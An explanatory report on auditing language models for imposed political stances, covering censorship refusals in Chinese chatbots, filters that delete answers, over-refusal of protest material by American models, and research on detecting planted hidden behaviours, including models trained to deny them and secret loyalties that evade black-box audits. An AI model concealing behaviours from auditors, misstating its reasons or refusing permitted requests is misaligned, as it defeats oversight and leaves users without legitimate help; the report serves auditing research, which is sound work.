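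The researchers generally put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order of the questions every time. They asked in simplified Chinese and in English, but asked Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A reply counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

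| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The two groups' refusal rates do not overlap, but Baichuan and ChatGLM have inaccuracy rates within the range of the GPT models. Baichuan's low inaccuracy rate may be misleading. If it is a share of all replies, 60% of which were refusals, then about a fifth of the answers Baichuan did give were completely wrong.

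Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer. Some disputed the question, as in the claim that there was no official information showing that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as in an account of internet censorship without the Great Firewall. A few were made up, including a description of the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. These made-up answers are the weakest evidence of censorship, because the GPT models' errors suggest that a model with little information about a subject may invent an answer even without a political rule.

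#### Why the pattern points to a mandate

Pan and Xu compared the mandate with two other explanations for the Chinese models' refusals. One is that the models refuse because of the text they learned from, in which case changing the language should greatly change how often they refuse. All the models tested in both languages did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The other explanation is that Chinese developers have weaker technology or different customers, which should affect answers to ordinary questions too. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less-sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. On these topics, the Chinese models refused far less often, at rates much closer to those of the American models.

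The main effect in the first section's sum is M, a model's departure from the others in every language, and it is concentrated on topics that the Chinese government censors. A company following a content rule would produce this pattern, while training on Chinese web text alone would probably produce a larger L.

Comparing languages does not completely remove the influence of training text. Decades of censorship have removed information about many protests and dissidents from the Chinese web. A Chinese developer may train on a larger share of Chinese text than an American one, and the gaps in that text could affect the model's English answers too. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases also includes "I do not know", so some real ignorance may count as refusal. Ignorance is a poor explanation for a refusal rate of 60%, but it could explain part of the difference.

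ChatGLM's developer released the tested version before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This difference may also be a sign that the Measures increased refusals. But ChatGLM came out of academic research, which may explain its lower refusal rate, and one early model is not enough for a before-and-after comparison.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals, because they could not compare DeepSeek with a version that the same company had built without the rules. They conclude only that regulation "may be an important factor". The case that the refusals were mandated is still stronger here than in most audits, mainly because the law is evidence of intent, which the answers cannot provide.

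A mandate can also have effects that officials probably didn't intend. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

### Does the language of the question matter?

Other audits disagree about whether Chinese models give different political answers in different languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that bias fell steeply from simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) to traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), and then to English. The researchers, most of them at Taiwan AI Labs, started with 1,200 news stories and had a model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about layoffs at one factory would become a question about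 the social effects of corporate downsizing. GPT-4o then labelled the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

| Share of answers labelled | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese propaganda, R1 | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| Chinese propaganda, o3-mini-high | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| Anti-American, R1 | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| Anti-American, o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

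Most of the rise in propaganda from English to Chinese appears in both models, as does the drop from simplified to traditional characters. The models differ much more in anti-American answers, where R1 gave 60 in simplified Chinese and o3-mini-high gave none. Article 4 does not require hostility to the United States, so the published mandate does not directly explain these answers. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on different text, or training for political compliance may have had a wider effect. The labels deserve some caution because GPT-4o and o3-mini-high come from the same company and only one person checked a sample of the labels.

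By contrast, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reported that questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin. Its testers put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen apps, using accounts set to New York. When they asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave nearly identical replies about China's "independent judiciary" without naming her. RSF published no counts by language, so its testers could have missed a moderate difference.

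| Audit | DeepSeek version | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | R1 | General questions without names | Propaganda almost only in Chinese |
| RSF | V3, in the app | Direct questions on sensitive subjects | Nearly identical in four languages |
| China Media Project | R1-0528 | 50 sensitive questions | Far more evasive in Chinese |
| *Bilingual Bias* | Chat | Ten questions about Taiwan | Closer to Beijing in English |
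| *Bilingual Bias* | R1 | Ten questions about Taiwan | Failed every question in both languages |
| *Model Audit* | V4 Pro | 828 questions about six countries | Small gap, favourable to China in both languages |

#### Versions

DeepSeek's models differ widely in how often they fully answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese. The China Media Project analysed results from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai for 50 sensitive questions. V3, released in December 2024, gave complete answers to 52% of them in Chinese. The first R1, released in January 2025, did so for 30%, and R1-0528, released that May, for 2%. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the first R1, so the gap between the two languages grew within four months, although the company, its country and that country's laws stayed the same.

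The China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's success brought closer government attention, as it has for other Chinese platforms. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for their own services. The project's suggestion is a reasonable guess about motive, but the models' answers alone can't confirm it. The sequence shows that an auditor has to report the exact model version and the date.

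#### Topics

Some positions appear in every language. Both versions of R1 claimed in English that Arunachal Pradesh, a state administered by India, has belonged to China since ancient times. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that R1 failed all ten questions of its Taiwan test in both languages. Huang and colleagues found almost no propaganda in R1's English answers, but they had removed the names of disputed places from their questions, so the questions would seldom have raised any territorial claims that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to defend.

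Subject matter therefore explains much of the disagreement between RSF and Taiwan AI Labs. RSF asked about subjects on which a company would most want the same answer in every language, while Huang and colleagues asked general questions, where a model has more freedom and may follow the tone of its training text.

The rules can't explain every fixed answer, though. No Chinese law obviously forbids discussing Donald Trump's dispute with Harvard University, but when asked about it in Chinese, R1-0528 gave only a diplomat's stock reply, that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. In English it answered in detail.

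#### Methods

RSF tested apps with their filters in place, while the other audits mostly used programming interfaces, which may lack some of those filters. The audits also counted different things. RSF would treat a polite refusal as censorship, but Huang and colleagues would not count it as propaganda.

The choice of Chinese script also matters, and it makes the most surprising result in the table less convincing. In the Taiwan test, DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, the Taiwanese legislator who wrote the study, asked the Chinese questions only in traditional characters. Much traditional Chinese text comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Huang and colleagues found much less propaganda in that script than in simplified Chinese. DeepSeek might have done worse in simplified Chinese than in English, which would remove Ko's reason for suspecting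 that the model was tuned for foreign audiences.

The difference between languages also rests on only four questions, which DeepSeek Chat passed in Chinese but failed in English, with none the other way round. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, but an exact calculation gives 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land on the same side. Any answer containing a phrase such as "One China principle" failed automatically, so an answer could fail for describing Beijing's position without endorsing it.

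#### A small gap in a strongly favourable model

As described earlier, judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China to its English ones only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. The state media team had to compare V4 Pro with other models to measure how favourable its English answers were.

*Cross-Model Audit* ranks nine models in two languages, giving 18 competitors. Two model judges compared answers from different models in the same language, and the team added the existing comparisons between each model's Chinese and English answers. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players from the results of their games. Each competitor *i* receives a strength *s*, and the estimated chance that its answer is the more favourable one is:

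P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

V4 Pro differs from other models far more than its own answers differ across languages. *Model Audit* puts its odds at about 40 times those of the average model, so against an average opponent its answer would be the more favourable one about 98% of the time (40/41). That is a log-odds of about 3.7, compared with about 0.4 for the 59% preference for its Chinese answers. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of judges.

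Like any win rate, these odds measure how often V4 Pro's answers are more favourable, not by how much. One of the two judges was an earlier DeepSeek model. The team left out the 22.5% of prompts that V4 Pro refused in at least one language.

V4 Pro's result could mean that DeepSeek imposed a stance in every language. Qwen's large shift during post-training shows that a Chinese company can produce such a stance at that stage. But V4 Pro's result could also come from training heavily on official text in both languages. Without V4 Pro's base model or training data, auditors cannot tell from its answers which explanation is right.

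### Reasoning, answers and deleted text

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for information that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not in its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. They ran the test through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

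Only 12 prompts produced no reasoning and no answer. In four of those cases the interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and in eight it returned a blank. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues checked how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many survived in the answer:

relevance = topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning × 100

The score would be 25 if the reasoning contained four of the topic's words and the answer contained one. The score was zero for 72 prompts, about 11%. These prompts mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and global warming, scored zero.

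Those 20 topics are a small sample for comparison. Even if R1 also dropped the keywords for 11% of harmless topics, a sample of 20 would include no such case about one time in ten. A score of zero can also exaggerate the omission, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the keywords. The pattern across subjects is more persuasive, because the omissions clustered in politics, legal institutions and history, and R1 dropped no topic entirely in technology or the environment.

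Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to. They prompted DeepSeek's V3 model with this reasoning and compared its reply with R1's actual answer. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "suggestion" often appeared only in V3's reply, which the researchers interpret as a sign of suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that V3 received a long piece of reasoning without further instructions, so its reply may sometimes have been a review of the writing. Words like "objective", "improve" and "suggestion", which are among those missing from R1's answers, would be natural in such a review. V3 also comes from the same company under the same rules, so its reply is not an uncensored standard.

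Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers is more useful than the reconstruction. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the omission isn't due to ignorance. But it could come from training or from software that acts between the reasoning and the answer, and DeepSeek's technical report does not say whether such software exists. The error message is clearer evidence of a separate filter, because the request failed before the model produced any text.

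#### Answers that vanish from the screen

Text that disappears after it is displayed is the most direct sign of a run-time filter. RSF's testers asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, then the whole answer vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write "Liu", presumably for Liu Xiaobo. A comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin disappeared in the same way.

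AIthropology Lab recorded a similar case on 17 November 2026, when its testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them. Its visible reasoning included the accurate statement that China's internet regulator targets "extreme feminism" in its campaigns. An apology and a suggestion to change the subject then replaced everything on the screen.

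Training text can make a model avoid a subject, but only software that somebody installed can delete sentences that have already reached the user. The deletion also shows that the trained model could produce the information, and the Spanish example shows that such a filter is not limited to Chinese questions. To learn what the filter looks for, an auditor would need to compare many deleted answers with answers to similar questions that were left in place.

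Pan and Xu found in manual tests that Ernie Bot's filters sometimes erased the whole conversation from the chat history after the bot told the user to change the subject. Their main study would have missed this because it used APIs, and an auditor who saves only the final screen may miss it too.

Filters only partly explain R1's refusals. *Bilingual Bias* cites a 2025 finding by Naseh and colleagues that these refusals carried over to smaller models trained on R1's output. A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not be copied into those models, so R1 itself must have learned at least some of the behaviour. DeepSeek evidently uses more than one layer of control, and removing the filter would not produce a neutral model.

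### Refusals without a known mandate

A positive control needs a negative control, a case where the test should find nothing. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that American models do not make a good negative control, even though no law tells their developers to protect Xi Jinping. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in English to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism and 14% of requests about five freer places.

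The averages conceal large differences. The Board's text gives these refusal rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Refusal rates rose less for restrictive countries in DeepSeek's two models (26 and 28 percentage points) than in Gemini 3 Pro (29), Llama (30) and Claude Sonnet (43). The Board reached every model through Google's or Microsoft's cloud and switched off the extra content filters there, so these refusals probably came from the trained models. Reluctance to criticise Xi is an unreliable sign of a Chinese mandate, since Claude and Llama each refused all five requests for a flyer about him.

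A model's refusals about other countries can help show whether its refusals about China reflect Chinese influence or general caution about protests in dangerous places. Claude Sonnet also refused every flyer about the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince, whom Beijing has no special reason to protect. General caution would explain that better than Chinese influence. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same caution when it refused a flyer about the Saudi government and mentioned Saudi law. A fairer test for a Chinese mandate would compare each model's refusals about China with its refusals about the other four restrictive countries, and check whether the difference is larger for DeepSeek.

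When they gave a yes-or-no opinion, the ten models taken together were also more likely to recommend that users support the authorities in freer places than in restrictive ones. Llama, which would not write a flyer against Xi, never recommended supporting an authority in a restrictive country, usually citing human rights. The models were less likely to recommend joining protests in restrictive countries, but they often gave the danger to protesters as the reason.

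Fear of local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places. For Claude Opus 4, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. The models may refuse more requests about Taiwan because its status is disputed. The Board's Taiwan table appears to swap the Gemini and DeepSeek figures, so it is unreliable for those models. It lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, although according to the text this model refused nothing, and the averages in the DeepSeek rows match Gemini's overall rates.

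The Board warns that models' own explanations do not reliably describe why they behaved as they did. Claude Sonnet, for example, responded that it could not make protest material about any political leader, but then wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump. The Board says it cannot determine whether the refusals came from training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. In ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the Associated Press reports that the Board also suggested companies may have weighed legal risks and liabilities. A company could do that without any government asking it to.

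Osmonbekov points out that the study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies. The Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy", meaning that a model extends a country's restrictions to people who live elsewhere. A model can therefore appear to an auditor to be following instructions when nobody is known to have given it any. Meta funds the Board, but according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the company had no role in the research, and its Llama was among the models with the largest differences.

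### The American order on ideological neutrality

The United States has also set political conditions for the language models its federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it opposes.

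The Chinese Measures forbid certain content in services offered to the public. The American order governs what the government buys, so a company willing to lose federal customers can ignore it. But a company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all users to keep the government's business.

The neutrality principle is hard to check from a model's answers because it depends on the developer's intent. A left-leaning stance would breach the principle if the developer trained it deliberately without disclosing it, but would not clearly do so if the model learned it from web text. Agencies would need to see training instructions and system prompts to tell these cases apart. The order also gives developers a new reason to impose a stance, since they might push a model to the right to avoid an accusation of bias and call the result neutral.

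To measure the order's effect, an auditor would have to ask the same questions of models released before and after July 2025. The Oversight Board's March 2026 test has no earlier results for comparison because it was the Board's first evaluation of language models. Even a before-and-after difference would not show that the order was the cause, because companies change their models for many reasons. Anthropic, for example, says that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and, Osmonbekov reports, gives it a score of 94% on the company's own test. Anthropic might have pursued even-handedness without the order. The change that Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 is similarly hard to attribute to the order, since xAI already had political aims of its own.

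The auditor could use models whose developers do not sell to the American government as a comparison group. If models for sale to federal agencies moved to the right after the order and the others did not, the order would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because developers are not independent of each other.

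## How well these audits would detect covert tampering

Auditors of Chinese chatbots know that a content rule exists because the government published it, but auditors looking for covert tampering have no such document. If they find nothing, they can't tell from that result alone whether the model is free of tampering or the audit missed it.

An audit can miss a tampered model or flag an untampered one. Its *detection rate* is the share of tampered models it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of untampered models it flags. Measuring either rate requires knowing which models have been tampered with, and outsiders don't know this about commercial chatbots. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model themselves, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor finds it.

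### Models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are odd but harmless, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Two are political: scepticism about laws that regulate AI, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods.

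The auditor was an AI agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions to find the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens of questions and notes, it had to name ten possible behaviours. A model judge counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
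| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers that the auditor begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model's internal activity steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering the models towards honesty made the results worse because they often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

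How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

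In one test, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might reveal a stance that depends on language, since a model trained on Chinese examples might write its invented users' messages in Chinese. This is a guess, because AuditBench does not test it.

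These success rates are not the detection rates an auditor of commercial models needs, because every model in the set had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it. Given an untampered model, the agent would still have had to name ten suspicions, all of them false. The procedure therefore could not have produced a useful false-alarm rate, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not report one. They also refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models, including two with the preference for Russia, which may have raised the success rates on those models.

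Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, because brief training on one subject tends to leave clear traces in a model. It can also leave accidental traces, as in the first version of AuditBench, where a mistake in the training data made some models add an invented user's reply to their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found the mistake, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

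### Comparisons with untampered models

If auditors miss a planted stance that a model barely shows, their methods are not necessarily at fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had made from the smaller Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and exceed plain Qwen's rate by over 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Seven models passed, but the one with the preference for Russia did not. This check doesn't apply to the Llama models behind the main results, though, and a subtle preference might show only in an average over many answers.

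Kane and colleagues also devised a test that compares a suspect model with an untampered one. They briefly train both on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of the trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form should learn it more readily. All seven models that had passed the check learned more readily, even though the examples only resembled their planted behaviours. So did five other models that ten attempts to force a confession had failed to distinguish from their controls.

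An auditor using this test doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviour, but does have to guess what the behaviour is. The auditor also has to choose the right size for the trainable part, because neither model learns anything if it is too small, and both learn equally well if it is too large. Kane and colleagues did not compare the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

Auditors would need far larger experiments to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. If an audit raises no alarm on seven untampered models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 untampered models without a single alarm. Few developers train large models from scratch, so most of the 300 would have to be variants of one another.

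### A test for changes over time

Instead of looking for an untampered model, an auditor can compare a chatbot with its own past. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that Levin and colleagues had designed to check whether a chatbot uses a particular system prompt. The auditor needs only the answers:

1. Ask a few questions on a topic, several times each, and keep the answers as a reference.
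2. Ask the same questions again later, the same number of times.
3. Use an embedding model to turn every answer into a list of numbers, then average the lists in each batch. Call the averages μ₁ and μ₂.
4. Calculate how closely the two averages point in the same direction: *s* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| × |μ₂|).
5. For each question, mix the old and new answers, deal them at random into two equal groups, and calculate *s* again. Repeat this many times.
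6. Calculate *p*, the share of these random deals in which *s* is as low as, or lower than, the real value.

If the chatbot has not changed, which answers are old and which are new makes no difference, so the real value of *s* should look like those from the random deals. If 12 of 1,000 deals give a value at least as low as the real one, *p* is 0.012. Kröger and Barkett report a change when *p* is below 0.05.

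Tampering was simulated by adding a religious or political slant to the system prompt. In the control pairs, both batches of answers came from the same prompt. The first two rows of the table combine the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Slant added to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A religious or secular worldview | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
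| Quiet sympathy with a conspiracy theory or political controversy | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian views, in Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |
| Total | 444 of 454 (97.8%) | 5 of 196 (2.6%) |

The second row is the most impressive, because the altered prompts told the models to let the belief influence their answers without stating it, and the questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality. The Grok result is narrower than it looks, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of Grok's long system prompt and detected that same change 37 times.

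The low false-alarm rate applies only when nothing has changed, because none of the control pairs included a harmless edit, such as an extra sentence about being concise. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test is extremely sensitive, and that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt. Correcting a spelling mistake could therefore set off the same alarm as adding a political rule. After an alarm, the auditor still has to score the answers to find out whether the stance has moved and in which direction.

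Frequent checks add false alarms. Testing 20 topics every week would produce about one false alarm a week, even if the chatbot never changed.

The test also needs a reference that the auditor can trust. If a developer imposed the stance before release, the old and new answers both contain it and the test won't detect it. Even Kröger and Barkett's "neutral" version of Grok used xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Their test measures departures from that instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction itself imposes a stance.

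The experiments tested only changes to system prompts, so their figures may not apply to a stance trained into the model. They also did not compare languages. The test is poorly suited to comparing Chinese answers directly with English ones, because it would probably detect the change of language itself. An auditor could instead run it separately in each language. If an update shifted only the Chinese answers, the auditor could then examine those more closely.

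### The Grok incidents

Grok also provides real cases of a changed instruction. The change mentioned in the first section was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. An xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) said that someone had altered the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation, telling Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had explained an incident in February the same way.

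People noticed the tampering with Grok without an audit because its replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users might have taken them for Grok's ordinary opinion. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often tampering happens or how long it lasts, because they leave out the successful attempts, which nobody has noticed.

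NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions after the chatbot began using that name in July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and pointed out that such models first learn from unfiltered online text. If that is right, the instruction brought out something Grok had already learned from its training data, and an audit that attributed the behaviour entirely to the data or entirely to the instruction would be wrong.

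A comparison across languages would probably have added little in either case. A system prompt precedes every conversation in every language, so it should mainly change M in the first section's sum, which cancels out of the language gap. Grok might have followed an English instruction less closely in Afrikaans or Zulu, which would have opened a gap, but outsiders can't check this for the May incident because, as Kröger and Barkett note, xAI never published the altered prompt. Comparing Grok's English answers from 13 and 14 May would have been enough to detect the change, but the auditor would have had to be testing Grok at the time, since a monthly check could easily have missed a change that lasted a few hours.

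xAI's response may be more useful to auditors than the incidents themselves. In the statement that IT-Online quotes, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. An auditor with access to the same model through a programming interface could run it with the published prompt, then use the similarity test to see whether the public chatbot answers in the same way. That is close to the purpose for which Levin and colleagues designed it. A mismatch would still need investigation, because the public version may also search the web or use other software. A match would leave open whether someone had trained a stance into the model.

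### No test of language comparisons

None of these planted-behaviour tests varied the language of the prompt to see whether auditors could find a stance that way. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), one of eight versions of Qwen 3 14B answers entirely in French when the prompt contains a rare marker, but that switch is itself the hidden behaviour. The test doesn't examine whether a model takes different sides in different languages.

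The English-only political training by Weeber and colleagues comes closest to a test of a planted stance across languages. They already knew what they had planted, so they did not test whether an auditor could discover it, and they did not count false alarms. Their result is still discouraging for an auditor who relies on gaps between languages, because the stance shifted nearly uniformly across them, which would have left very little gap to find.

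No published study has measured the error rates of language-based audits, so they might catch most tampered models or hardly any.

Researchers could measure the audits' detection and false-alarm rates by planting the same stance in one language in some models and in several languages in others. They would also need models retrained just as much on harmless material, because comparing tampered models only with untouched ones might measure the effects of retraining itself. Auditors would then compare answers across languages without knowing which models had been tampered with. The experiment should start from several developers' models, since a gap between languages that is unusual for one model may be normal for another.

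### False alarms when tampering is rare

Suppose that ten of 1,000 models are tampered with, and an auditor flags every model that answers more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. In the state media team's tests, every current commercial model showed this gap. If all 1,000 models show it, the auditor flags all of them, and ten of the 1,000 alarms, or 1%, are correct. The auditor would expect the same share from picking models at random. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the presence of a gap does not help the auditor identify tampered models.

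An auditor could do better by flagging only unusually large gaps. Suppose this detects 80% of tampered models and falsely flags 20% of the others. Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

- Of the 10 tampered models, the auditor flags 8.
- Of the 990 untampered models, the auditor flags 198.
- Of the 206 alarms, 8 are true, or about 4%.

About 96% of developers accused on this evidence would be innocent. The audit would be more reliable for clearing models than for identifying tampering. Only two of the 794 unflagged models, or about 0.25%, would have been tampered with, compared with 1% of all the models audited.

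Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal. The next table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 8 | 4% |
| 5% | about 50 | 8 | 14% |
| 1% | about 10 | 8 | 45% |

Reaching 1% would be hard because gaps between languages have many innocent causes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that changing the language alone shifted ordinary models' scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that even the official versions of a questionnaire may not measure quite the same thing in two languages, so a gap can come from the questionnaire rather than the model. Using too few paraphrases also adds random differences.

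The 80% detection rate may also be too high. Suppose five of the ten tampered models have the same imposed stance in every language. The stance would not widen the gaps between their answers in different languages, so the auditor would flag these models no more often than untampered ones, or one of the five on average. If the auditor still catches four of the other five, true alarms fall to five out of 203, or about 2.5%.

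Nobody knows whether 1% is the right starting probability, either. An auditor with good reason to suspect one model, such as a leaked instruction, might start at 30%. The same alarm, with the same error rates, would raise the probability of tampering to about 63%. A gap between languages is therefore more useful for following up a specific suspicion than for screening every model on the market.

### Evidence that improves the odds

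The effect of an alarm is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds of tampering before the alarm are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by 80/20 = 4, giving 4 to 99. A second alarm from an equally good test would give 16 to 99, or about 14%, and a third would give 64 to 99, or about 39%. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If the second test reuses a slanted translation from the first, its alarm adds almost no evidence. The auditor should therefore look for evidence from tests with different weaknesses.

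The easiest addition to these audits is to ask peer models the same questions in the same language, as in Pan and Xu's study. Its weakness is that the peers may have acquired the same stance from one another.

An auditor can also compare a model with its earlier versions. A sudden change on one sensitive subject, with no change on similar subjects, narrows the search to a particular update. But developers change many things in each update, and an early version may already contain the stance. Kröger and Barkett's test could help an auditor choose which updates to examine, as long as the auditor does not treat each flagged change as proof of tampering.

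If auditors can get the base model, comparing it with the post-trained model helps show whether a stance appeared during post-training, as in Bladon and Bent's study of Qwen 2.5. This comparison does not help show whether someone slanted the text used to train the base model.

Training records come closest to direct evidence, because an auditor can read the examples that taught the model its stance. They matter most when the stance rarely shows. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that loyalties which appear only under narrow conditions have largely escaped audits without inside access. When a monitoring model read samples of the training data instead, it picked out planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. The auditor has to know that the records are complete, because an intruder may have deleted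 some and a developer who imposed the stance has a reason to withhold them.

#### Comparing models' internal activity

A stance that doesn't show in a model's answers may still be detectable in its *activations*, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. In AuditBench, though, no tool that used activations did as well overall as the best prompting tools, but some helped with particular models. For one version of the model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a tool that lists recurring patterns in the activations, and 14 with a tool that describes the activations in words.

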